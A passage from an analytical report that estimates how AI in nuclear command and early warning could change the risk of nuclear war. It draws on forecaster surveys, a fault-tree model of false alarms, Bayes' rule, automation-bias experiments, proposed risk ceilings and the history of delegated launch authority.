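Of the survey's categories, inadvertent detonation is the closest match to early-warning errors, because its criteria include false alarms, misread training exercises, weather and malfunctions. The median expert considers an inadvertent detonation slightly more likely than a deliberate one (1.3% against 1.0%), while the median superforecaster considers it one-fifth as likely (0.1% against 0.5%). If early-warning errors are AI's main contribution to the risk, the estimate of that contribution depends more on which group's figures are used than on almost anything about the technology.

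By the experts' medians, an inadvertent detonation would raise the chance of a catastrophe (10 million deaths by 2045) to only about 15%. Inadvertent detonations would matter more in a study of any nuclear use, because the same medians imply that they make up 57% of all deliberate or inadvertent detonations (1.3 / 2.3).

Under these criteria, a launch on a false alarm could also count as deliberate. A detonation counts as deliberate if the state responsible does not publicly call it accidental or inadvertent, and a government that had killed thousands of people by mistake might well not admit it. A panel of experts could still rule the event inadvertent, and it could then meet both definitions.

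For weaker second-strike forces, the survey asked whether most of an expert panel would agree in 2030 that better detection had made the missile submarines of China, Russia or the United States significantly less reliable for retaliation. The median respondent would not change their forecast of catastrophe if this happened, so the relative risk is 1 and the pathway's share is zero. Guest gives this pathway 45% of AI's effect.

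The contradiction is smaller than it looks, partly because the question covers only submarines, while Guest's pathway also includes mobile launchers and hacking. The question requires an actual loss of reliability by 2030, so an official announcement in 2028 that submarines will be vulnerable by 2035 would not count. It also leaves out leaders' mistaken fears that their forces are vulnerable, which Guest's estimate relies on heavily. The median hides substantial disagreement among respondents. Many thought that more detectable submarines would change the risk, but they disagreed about whether it would rise or fall.

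About 60% of superforecasters would raise their forecast after an accidental detonation, but their median relative risk is reported as 1, presumably because most of the increases were too small to show after rounding. Around 15% of participants would lower their forecast, some because an accident could serve as a wake-up call. The zero for submarines means that the typical respondent saw no net effect. A mean would give more weight to a minority who saw a large effect. For example, if 60% of respondents answered 1 and 40% answered 1.5 (invented figures), the median would be 1 and the mean 1.2.

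Another question, closer to AI, was whether a panel would agree in 2030 that nuclear weapons and their command systems had become significantly more vulnerable to non-nuclear threats. The panel would consider more accurate conventional missiles, cyberattacks, and advances in data analysis that make submarines and mobile missiles easier to find. A companion question was whether conventional and nuclear forces had become more intertwined, for instance through shared command systems or missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. Williams and colleagues list this growing entanglement among the events that raised forecasts by a smaller amount.

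An event that raises the risk by a smaller amount could still have a large share if it is likely enough. Suppose that entanglement has a 50% chance of increasing and a relative risk of only 1.1 (both numbers are invented). Its share would be 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 10%, almost four times that of an inadvertent detonation. AI would probably have its effect through slow changes of this kind, and forecasts about dramatic events are a poor guide to them.

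On automated command, the survey asked for the probability that by 2030 all eight states that publicly declare nuclear weapons, a group that excludes Israel, would have stated that humans will remain in control of launches. The statement would not have to mention AI, and it would be enough for the other states to make the same declaration that France, the United Kingdom and the United States have already made. Such a statement might signal better relations without changing any launch procedure, so a forecast conditional on it would be weak evidence about the danger of automation itself. The survey asked a parallel question about an agreement between nuclear states not to conduct cyberattacks on one another's command systems.

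No question isolates the risk from false information in a crisis, although some respondents who gave higher forecasts wrote that disinformation and misunderstanding could lead to escalation. The closest evidence comes from their views on a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, the policy they thought would help most. The median expert expected it to cut the risk by 25% and the median superforecaster by 15%, and many respondents cited the need to prevent misunderstandings in a crisis. This suggests that they consider misunderstanding a substantial part of the danger, but their answers don't show how much of it would come from fabricated material. Some also worried that a state might use the network itself to spread misinformation.

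None of the surveyed events is a preventive war over a lead in AI. The closest is fighting between China and the United States, whatever the cause. The median expert gave it a 10% probability and a relative risk of 1.8, for a share of about 9%.

### The policy on AI in nuclear command

The second survey asked directly about AI. Under the proposed policy, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) would develop a joint framework for judging the risks of AI in NC3. The framework would cover features of the software, such as its error rate, transparency and vulnerability to cyberattack, and how the military uses it, including the task's importance and the degree of autonomy. The five states would then agree to a moratorium on uses they jointly judged high-risk and start talks on AI-enabled cyberattacks against NC3.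 Lower-risk uses would remain allowed.

The median expert thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 4% to 40%. No one in either group thought the policy would increase the risk, while 22% of experts and 14% of superforecasters expected no effect. The median expert expected the same cut from failsafe reviews, in which each nuclear-armed state would search its own systems for ways that an accident or false alarm could lead to a launch.

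Unlike the questions about events, the questions about policies told respondents to count only causal effects and to ignore what adopting a policy would reveal about relations between states. The answers therefore allow a rough estimate of how much AI adds. If the policy works entirely by removing dangerous uses of AI, the experts' answers imply that those uses account for 20% of the risk. This attributable fraction corresponds to a relative risk of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. The superforecasters' answers imply a relative risk of 1 / 0.93, or about 1.08.

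Guest's two pathways that bear most directly on nuclear command, delegated launch and degraded information, together raise his baseline by 15%, a relative risk of 1.15. This falls between the two groups' estimates. The comparison is approximate because Guest estimated the probability of nuclear war over 30 years, while the survey covers a catastrophe by 2045.

The policy's effect may understate what respondents believe AI adds, because the moratorium would stop only the uses that all five governments considered unacceptable and would leave out India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. It may also overstate that amount, because talks among the five could reduce the danger in ways unrelated to AI, and respondents could properly count that reduction as an effect of the policy.

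The policy excludes the other four nuclear states, which makes a 20% reduction in overall risk harder to achieve than it seems. Respondents attributed a combined 33% of the risk to the rivalries between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran, and none of the five is a main party to either. If the policy had no effect on those rivalries, it would have to cut the remaining risk by 0.20 / 0.67, or about 30%, to reduce the total by 20%. Some respondents may have expected other nuclear states to follow the example of the five.

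The policies also overlap. Multiplying the experts' median relative risks for the survey's six general policies gives 0.35, a 65% cut in risk, but the median expert expected a 50% cut when Williams and colleagues asked about all six together. A government that had already done a thorough failsafe review would presumably have found some of the dangerous uses of AI, so the AI policy would then cut the risk by less than 20%. The superforecasters' estimates show no such overlap, because their separate medians multiply to 0.64 and they put the relative risk under the combined policies at 0.58.

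The effect in percentage points is smaller than multiplying the medians suggests, because the median of a set of products generally differs from the product of the medians. Among experts, a 20% cut to a 5% baseline would be 1 percentage point, but the median reduction was 0.5 points. Among superforecasters, a 7% cut to a 1% baseline would be 0.07 points, but the median reduction was 0.04. The gap was proportionally much larger for ratifying the treaty that bans nuclear tests. Experts' median relative effect was 10%, which would be 0.5 points on their baseline, but their median reduction was 0.05.

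The median expert gave the AI policy a 20% chance of adoption, the highest of the six policies, and a 30% chance if a non-profit organisation received $500 million to promote it. The median superforecaster gave it 9%, or 12% with that funding.

### Whether the answers fit together

By the experts' median estimates, ruling out inadvertent detonations altogether would remove only 2.6% of the risk, even though a false warning that leads to an inadvertent launch is the most obvious way for AI in NC3 to cause a catastrophe. The AI policy would remove 20%. For superforecasters, the figures are 0.2% and 7%.

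Much of the experts' gap arises because the question about detonations stopped at 2030, while the catastrophe could happen at any time up to 2045. If the yearly chance of an inadvertent detonation stayed constant, 1.3% over about six years would become 4.5% over 21. With the same relative risk of 3, the share would be 0.045 × 2 / 0.955, or about 9%. If the yearly chance rose as armed forces adopted more AI, the share would be larger. For superforecasters, the same adjustment raises the share only to about 0.7%, a tenth of the effect they expected from the policy.

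AI in NC3 could also contribute to wars that fall outside the survey's definition of inadvertent. Software that gave leaders a misleading picture of a conventional battle, or pushed them to decide too quickly, might lead them to use nuclear weapons first without believing they were already under attack. Some respondents similarly argued that failsafe reviews could improve decision-making in a crisis as well as prevent accidents. Others expected little from the reviews because they thought accidents contribute little to nuclear risk. By that reasoning, the AI policy would also do little, unless AI makes deliberate war more likely as well.

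Some individuals' answers are easier to reconcile than the medians. A quarter of the experts put the chance of an inadvertent detonation by 2030 at 10% or more. With the median relative risk of 3, a probability of 10% gives a share of 22%, enough to account for the policy's whole effect. The superforecasters' answers are harder to defend, because only a quarter of them put the chance above 0.5%, and a probability of 0.5% gives a share of 1% with the same relative risk.

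The format of the questions may explain part of the remaining gap. People asked how much a sensible-sounding policy would help may be reluctant to answer "almost nothing", and may instead choose a small number such as 5% or 10%, however rare the events the policy would prevent. The answers about failsafe reviews are consistent with this: superforecasters expected the reviews to cut the risk by 10%, although they considered both accidental and inadvertent detonations extremely unlikely. More experienced experts tended to be more sceptical about what the policies would achieve. The experts' 20% for the AI policy is therefore probably too high as a measure of how much risk AI adds through NC3, and the 2.6% for inadvertent detonation is too low, because it stops at 2030 and leaves out wars that begin in other ways.

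### The respondents and later panels

Williams and colleagues chose experts for their knowledge of nuclear policy and did not require knowledge of AI. Most came from universities and think tanks. Few had worked in government, so the sample probably includes few people who know in detail how a nuclear power tests its warning software. Few experts came from eastern Europe or East Asia, which matters because several of the rivalries involve Russia, China and the Koreas. The survey was available only in English. The experts answered in the spring and summer of 2024, before most of the AI systems now in use existed.

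The relative risks come from fewer people than the probabilities, partly because Williams and colleagues removed inconsistent answers. These included forecasts that a respondent would raise both if an event happened and if it did not, and forecasts that contradicted the respondent's written reasons. Fifty of the 151 respondents lost at least one answer, but the removed answers made up less than 5% of all the forecasts analysed. For inadvertent detonation, all 110 experts gave a probability, but only 88 contributed to the relative risk.

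Later projects have used similar methods. In a 2025 pilot study, the Carnegie Endowment examined how far skilled forecasters and subject experts agree on the probability of nuclear use and later escalation. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), an Institute for Security and Technology project with the forecasting platform Metaculus, covers AI and nuclear weapons together.

Shorter-term forecasts could also help, because they can be checked within months. In Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap*, James Newport of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting describes breaking a possible nuclear conflict into the events that would come before it and forecasting each one. The centre produced such forecasts within 12 hours during tensions between India and Pakistan and the conflict between Israel and Iran. The same approach could be applied to a false alarm or a dispute over an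 AI system. It would test how well forecasters judge the early steps, but not the last step, from crisis to catastrophe.

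## How are early-warning errors turned into a probability of war?

A fault tree calculates the chance of a launch on a false alarm from separate figures, including how often false alarms happen and how often leaders would believe one. An expert can put that chance at 1.3% without giving either figure. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler built a fault tree for war between the United States and Russia in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013). They did not consider AI, but AI would change several of their inputs.

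### From an alarm to a launch

The tree follows the procedure at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks with satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track missiles in flight. When one type of sensor indicates a possible attack, staff hold a missile display conference and investigate. If another type of sensor confirms the signal, they hold a threat assessment conference. If they have high confidence in the warning, they call a missile attack conference, where the president and the defence secretary decide whether to launch a response before incoming missiles could disrupt it. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia's procedure is roughly the same.

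In the tree, inadvertent war happens when a false alarm reaches leaders and they launch. In calm periods, the tree assumes that both governments want evidence from both satellites and radar, so only an alarm that has led to a threat assessment conference can go further. In a crisis, one type of sensor may be enough, and an alarm from a display conference can reach leaders if staff fail to explain it in time. The tree also includes a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like the start of a missile strike, but this possibility adds little to the total.

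False alarms enter as a Poisson process, which treats them as independent events with a constant average rate. As in the formulas of Baum and colleagues and of Hellman, the rates for different routes add, and each is multiplied by the probability of every further step:

λ = sum over alarm types of (alarms per year × probability of each further step)

The annual probability is then 1 − exp(−λ), as before.

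A calculation with average values shows how the calm-period branch works. NORAD held six threat assessment conferences in the seven years from 1977 to 1983. At that rate the two countries together would have about 1.7 a year, or 63 over the 37 years that the model covers. For an event that has never happened in n opportunities, Barrett and colleagues use the probability distribution f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, which has an average of 1/(n + 2). The chance that a threat assessment conference leads to an attack conference is then 1/65, or 1.5%. Their average chance that leaders would launch in a calm period is one in three, so:

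1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0087, or 0.9% a year

The full model, which draws 10,000 random combinations of inputs from their ranges, gives about 1% a year for this branch.

The one-in-three figure comes from a single incident in 1995, when Russian warning systems mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible American submarine missile. Russia's leaders considered a nuclear response but decided against it. With n = 1, the formula gives 1/3. The incident also complicates the previous step, because Barrett and colleagues describe it as roughly equivalent to an attack conference. Counting it as one promotion out of 63 would raise the 1.5% to about 3% and the 0.9% to about 1.7%.

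### Records and judgments behind the inputs

| Input | Range in the model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Display conferences | 43 to 255 a year in each country | NORAD records, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year in each country | NORAD records, 1977–1983 |
| Chance that a crisis begins | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's reading of the Cold War |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
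| Average time to explain an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
| Time available to decide | Almost none to about 25 minutes | Earlier analysts' best and worst guesses |
| Chance of launch in a calm period | 0 to 100%, average 33% | One incident |
| Chance of launch in a crisis | 0 to 100%, average 50% | No applicable case |

Only the first two rows come from counts of alarms, and those counts are all American and more than forty years old. NORAD has not released such figures since the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues apply the American counts to both countries and to the whole period since 1975. The crisis figures have some basis in history, although an analyst has to decide which events qualify as crises. Hellman's best estimate of one crisis in 50 years includes only Cuba, and his upper estimate includes three crises. No cases are available for estimating the chance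 of launch in a crisis, so the model treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

By these figures, the two countries spend an average of a little over half a day per year in crisis (2.7% × 21.5 days), or about 0.16% of the time. But crises account for about half of the estimated risk, so a day of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day.

Much of that danger depends on how long staff have to check an alarm. If w is the time available and y is the average time needed to explain a false alarm, the chance that it is still unexplained when time runs out is

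P(unresolved) = exp(−w/y)

With the model's most likely values for a crisis, y is 3.5 minutes. Russia has about 16 minutes to check an apparent attack by land-based missiles, so about 1% of those alarms remain unexplained. The United States has about 3 minutes to check an apparent submarine attack, which leaves about 40% unexplained. Russia has practically no time to check such an attack, so nearly all of those alarms would remain unexplained.

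### The resulting range

The median estimate of the annual probability of inadvertent war is 0.9%, and the mean is 2%. The middle 90% of results run from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range. When Barrett and colleagues instead assumed that leaders never believe a false alarm in calm periods, the median fell to 0.3%, and the middle 90% of results ran from 0.001% to 5%. The results therefore depend heavily on whether leaders would ever launch without a crisis, and one incident in the historical record bears on that question.

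The absence of war since 1975 does little to narrow the range. At 2% a year, the chance of 37 years without an inadvertent war is 0.98^37, or about 47%. Barrett and colleagues calculate that the record is long enough to reject, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 8% a year.

Other estimates suggest that the median is too high. Hellman's figure of about 1% a year covers every route to war between the two countries, so a rate of 0.9% for false alarms alone would leave little probability for deliberate war. The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed put the probability of an inadvertent detonation by 2030, involving any country, at 1.3%, or about 0.2% a year. That is about a quarter of the model's median for two countries. Barrett and colleagues expect that their wide ranges overstate some probabilities, though they also omit some ways the systems might fail. They advise giving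 more weight to the ranges and trends than to any particular number.

### What AI would change

AI would probably affect three inputs: how often false alarms happen, how likely people are to believe them, and how long they have to check them. The United States already uses simple rule-based AI to combine warning data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop with 30 specialists. Machine learning could take over more of this work. (Systems that could launch without a human decision would remove a step from the tree altogether.)

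In the published model, Barrett and colleagues found that assuming fewer false alarms since 1975 lowers the risk less than proportionately. With fewer past alarms, there is less evidence that staff can stop one from reaching leaders, so the estimated chance that each alarm reaches them goes up. In the calculation above, halving the alarm rate cuts the number of past alarms from 63 to about 32 and raises that chance from 1.5% to 3%, so the result barely changes.

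Better software installed today would reduce future alarms without changing the past record, so this would be the wrong way to represent it. If the chance of promotion stayed at 1.5%, halving the alarms would halve the risk from calm periods.

People's response to alarms may also change. If AI halved the number of false alarms but made each one two and a half times as likely to lead to a launch (both multipliers are invented), the calm-period risk would rise from 0.87% to about 1.1% a year. If people's response stayed the same, the risk would fall to about 0.44%. Software that halves false alarms therefore lowers the risk only if it less than doubles the chance that each one leads to a launch.

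### Bayes' rule and the meaning of an alarm

How much an alarm should be believed depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack after an alarm:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

Suppose that a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. On a calm day, suppose that the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000. Then:

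(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 1%

In 100,000 such days there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack. On a day in a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 100, the same alarm means something very different:

(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 91%

The detector is equally accurate in both cases. A leader who launched on a 91% probability would still be wrong about once in eleven alarms.

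NORAD's rules had a similar effect. Barrett and colleagues cite the nuclear scholar Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that a positive indication from any two justified high confidence. If intelligence already suggested that an attack was likely, a false alarm from one type of sensor could be enough to justify high confidence.

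Better software would make alarms rarer and more credible. If the detector gave a false alarm only once in 10,000 quiet days, an alarm on a calm day would have about a 9% chance of meaning a real attack, instead of 1%. In the crisis example, the chance would rise from 91% to 99%. Leaders who knew this would have reason to trust alarms more, and fewer would question a false one. In a crisis, if leaders already had an even chance of launching, the extra trust could at most double that chance, which would not cancel out a tenfold reduction in false alarms. In calm periods the chance of launching could rise much further, since only about 1 in 200 threat assessment conferences leads to a launch in the calculation above.

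These figures assume that the detector's error rate is the same in a crisis as in peacetime, which may not be true. Chatham House notes that there is little data from nuclear crises to train AI on, so a system might misread signals in a real one. If false alarms became ten times as frequent in a crisis, the 91% in the example would fall to 50%, but operators relying on the peacetime error rate would still believe it was 91%.

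In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the alarm because a real attack would probably involve many more missiles and because he knew the system was new. He did not report an attack, and the cause turned out to be sunlight and clouds. Petrov was using the reasoning behind Bayes' rule when he combined the alarm with what he knew about how the United States would attack and how reliable the detector was. An officer who sees only a confident classification from a neural network, with no explanation, would find it harder to reason this way.

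### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias would raise the chance that an alarm passes from one step to the next. The closest experiments use military tasks that are much simpler than nuclear warning. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. An AI or a human analyst then usually gave a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

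Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. After AI advice, the chance of changing was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Whether people switched more often for a human or an AI depended on how the adviser was described. They switched more often for a human when the adviser was described as well tested, and more often for an AI when it was described as still in testing.

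In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

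Those percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they also count trials where the AI was right. In a regression limited to rounds with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates better match the fault tree's question of how people respond to a false alarm.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that distrust of AI was more common than excessive trust. The 45% figure may be too high. They say they counted only rounds where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are almost as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). Some of the "rejections" were probably cadets keeping a first answer that was already right.

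The comparison between cadets and the public has other weaknesses. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right, while the public got 52%, little better than guessing. The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but their design cannot show that military training caused it. They also did not test errors of omission, in which people miss an attack because the machine gives no warning.

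Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but hardly more often for AI than for a human analyst. The effect of testing matters for nuclear warning because any software used there would presumably be extensively tested. The small gap between AI and human advisers suggests that replacing a human analyst with AI might make little difference to how often officers accept a false report, at least in simple tasks. Officers already rely on machines and on one another, so the risk AI adds depends on this difference, not on the total rate of automation bias.

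Evidence from other fields also suggests that expertise reduces automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the result, and studies that combined experts with realistic tasks found much weaker effects. Warning officers are trained for their work, as those experts were, but they face extreme time pressure and have almost no experience of real attacks.

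Military accidents have involved both too much and too little trust in automated systems. In 2003, failures in the automated identification system of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that crews had become used to relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected the ship's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down, killing everyone on board.

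### The case for better sensing

Several analysts expect AI to make false alarms less likely. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) argues that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks by processing large amounts of data quickly. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) similarly suggests that automation could give warning staff a better picture of events. It also predicts that most nuclear states will be cautious about further automation, except where human-machine teams could help catch false alarms or where a state fears losing its ability to retaliate.

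Pattern-recognition software is better suited to catching some false alarms than others. Barrett and colleagues list weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and training tapes loaded at the wrong time among the past causes. The software might learn to distinguish weather from a missile. A training tape is harder to catch because its data look like a real attack, so the software would need to check where the data came from.

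AI could also help by shortening the time needed to explain an alarm. If that time, y, fell from 3.5 minutes to 1.75, the share of apparent submarine attacks on the United States still unexplained after 3.25 minutes would fall from 40% to 16%. Russia would gain very little because it has almost no time to analyze an alarm. Countries with the shortest warning times face the greatest danger from false alarms but would benefit least from faster analysis.

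Changes unrelated to AI could also add decision time. In the Barrett model, if both countries credibly moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median annual risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, with no change in the number of alarms. If each country kept its forces off alert half the time without the other being able to tell, the median would fall to 0.5%. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop also said that decision time could be gained without AI, and the workshop's report recommends comparing any AI proposal with simpler alternatives.

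Like SIPRI, some workshop participants worried that the software might rush leaders instead, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that competition over AI could also rush them. AI therefore gives leaders more time only if they use the minutes it saves to check the warning rather than to act sooner.

No one appears to have published the Barrett fault tree with inputs adjusted for AI. The difficulty is that there are no public figures for how AI would change any of the three inputs in a real warning centre. The model itself is easy to rerun. According to the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to the article, it runs on an ordinary laptop in about a minute, and readers can change the inputs with a free version of the program.

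### A numerical ceiling on launch risk

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that promises to keep a person in control of launches are not enough, because that person may be acting on false information. They propose that states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, and suggest 1 in 10,000,000 a year as an example. Their definition of accidental launch includes launches based on false data, which this report calls inadvertent.

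The idea comes from nuclear power regulation. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Engineers use fault trees and event trees to estimate whether a reactor meets such a target. Saltini and Pan propose doing the same for AI in nuclear command. An analysis might start with software reporting a threat that does not exist, then estimate the chance that backup systems and operators all fail to catch the error.

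The fault tree's median estimate of 0.9% a year is 90,000 times the ceiling, and even the bottom of the range in its more optimistic version, 0.001%, is 100 times the ceiling. If the model is anywhere near right, the existing systems would fail the test without any AI. A state could install software that halved its risk and still be tens of thousands of times over the limit. Saltini and Pan also suggest a broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, which would be a more useful test of the software itself. Hellman has mentioned an even lower rate as acceptable, 1 in 100,000,000 a year, which he compares to the risk of an extinction-level asteroid.

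Suppose that software reports a false threat once a year, and that two automatic checks and two human ones each miss the error 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of a launch is 1 in 100,000,000 a year, which is within the limit. But if misplaced trust in the software makes both human checks fail 8% of the time, roughly the rate at which cadets followed wrong advice, the chance is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.08, or 8 in 1,000,000, which is 80 times the limit. The result depends mostly on whether the people checking the software make the same mistake for the same reason.

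No government could confirm by waiting that it meets a limit of 1 launch in 10,000,000 years, because showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years without a launch. Testing the parts separately is more practical. For example, 300 realistic trials without a failure would show that a check fails less than about 1% of the time. But the trials would have to reproduce a nuclear crisis, and testing parts separately would not show how often they fail together. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods handle human and organisational factors poorly, and that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence.

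Verification between states would be even harder. Saltini and Pan argue that promises about specific AI systems are very difficult to verify, but a rival would find it no easier to check a probability calculated from secret data about a state's own warning system. The ceiling might still give a government a reason to collect the data. In a 2016 paper for RAND, a policy research organisation, Barrett wrote that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

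Participants in the 2025 workshop likewise knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging where to use AI in nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that five defence and nuclear agencies write a common framework for the Pentagon's AI office and US Strategic Command to apply. The two would test how often the software invents information when given data similar to what it would receive in service. They would also test it with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate hacking attacks on it.

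These tests would produce some of the missing inputs, especially the chance that an operator accepts a false warning. The memo does not set a maximum acceptable risk, and much of the evidence would be classified, so outside analysts might still have to make their own estimates.

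## How much would automated or delegated command add?

In the fault tree, a false alarm causes a war only if leaders believe it and order a launch. A state could weaken that last check by letting a machine fire whenever certain conditions hold, or by keeping the decision with a leader who leans on software for advice. Either way, three factors multiply:

added rate per year = P(a state adopts the arrangement) × (errors per year that call for a launch) × P(nobody stops the error)

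Guest's estimate gives a sense of how large this product would have to be. His 30% share for delegated launch comes to 0.9 percentage points over 30 years on the assumed 10% baseline, or about 0.03% a year. Suppose there is a 20% chance, in any given year, that some state has such an arrangement in service. The arrangement would then have to start a war about once in 670 years of operation to produce 0.03% a year. If the chance is only 1%, it would have to start one about once in 33 years. (The 20% and the 1% are invented.)

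### Forecasts of AI in nuclear command

The closest thing to a published figure for adoption is a set of forecasts from the Institute for Security and Technology, made in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. The forecasters were professionals from the top 2% of Metaculus users. Their median probability that a country would integrate a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) into its NC3 by January 2028 was 20% for the United States and 15% for China. Both figures count only integration that becomes public by 2038.

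Secrecy has a large effect on these numbers. One forecaster put the chance of adopting neural networks at 70% for China and 60% for the United States, but the chance that the public would find out at only 15% for China and 35% for the United States. That makes the chance of publicly known adoption 10.5% for China and 21% for the United States. The group as a whole also thought China was more likely to adopt them, so its higher figure for the United States reflects American openness. For both countries, the chance of adoption, secret or not, must be higher than the published figure.

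However, 20% is far too high as a forecast of delegated launch. The question covered trajectory planning, the selection and ranking of targets, and technical jobs such as removing noise from signals and resisting jamming. None of these lets a machine launch a weapon. Forecasters thought the most likely uses were noise removal and trajectory planning, with older systems running alongside to check the results. Software that ranks targets could shape the options a leader sees, so the forecast is somewhat relevant to AI as an adviser. The institute did not ask how likely either country was to delegate a launch, and none of the other works discussed here gives a probability for it.

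### Pledges of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch, and the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop.

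Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found that all five permanent members of the Security Council rejected complete automation, but she could not tell how far they agreed on what a human in the loop means. American, British and French statements were the clearest. Chinese official documents did not specify AI's role in nuclear weapons, and Russia was even less transparent. Some Russian specialists wrote about using AI to help plan retaliation, and perhaps to transmit launch orders semi-automatically.

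A state could also technically keep such a pledge while its leader acted on whatever the software recommended. All five governments or their experts saw AI as useful for decision support. The pledges are therefore some evidence against machines firing by themselves, but almost none against leaders relying heavily on software for advice.

### Would any government delegate a launch?

A guest commentator in AI Frontiers thinks no government will let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Nobody has data from a nuclear war to train such a system on, and an enemy could try to fool it with manipulated inputs. The political argument is stronger. Leaders have great confidence in their own judgement, and the commentator finds it absurd that they would hand over the most important decision of their lives. Voters would punish an elected leader who proposed it, and authoritarian leaders guard their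 power even more closely. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order the use of nuclear weapons. Researchers who examined more than 9,000 of the Chinese military's requests for AI proposals found none about nuclear decisions.

The strongest counterexample is Dead Hand, or Perimeter, the Soviet system that Guest considered less automatic than its reputation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked:

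1. Someone had to turn the system on.
2. It then watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, using radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors.
3. If it detected one, it checked whether there was still a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

A mistaken launch through Dead Hand would have required several failures at once. A false report of a missile in flight would not have been enough, because the sensors detected explosions, and the official could still refuse to launch. But the Soviet leadership had accepted that someone else would make the decision in some circumstances, and American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority to commanders in some circumstances. Leaders who will not give up the decision while they can make it may still arrange for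 it to be made after their deaths. This history weakens the argument that leaders are too confident in their own judgment to delegate. It does support the narrower claim that they are reluctant to delegate to machines, since in these cases the authority passed to people.

A state might also automate its launches to frighten its rivals. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer does not take this into account unless someone programs it to. A leader who activates an automatic system therefore makes the threat more believable by giving up the chance to back down.

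Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public (*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026). Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. In one version, an automated system would attack if Russian sensors detected an intervention. In another, people controlled the launch. Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat when it was automated. Members of parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, but on average they did not find it more believable.

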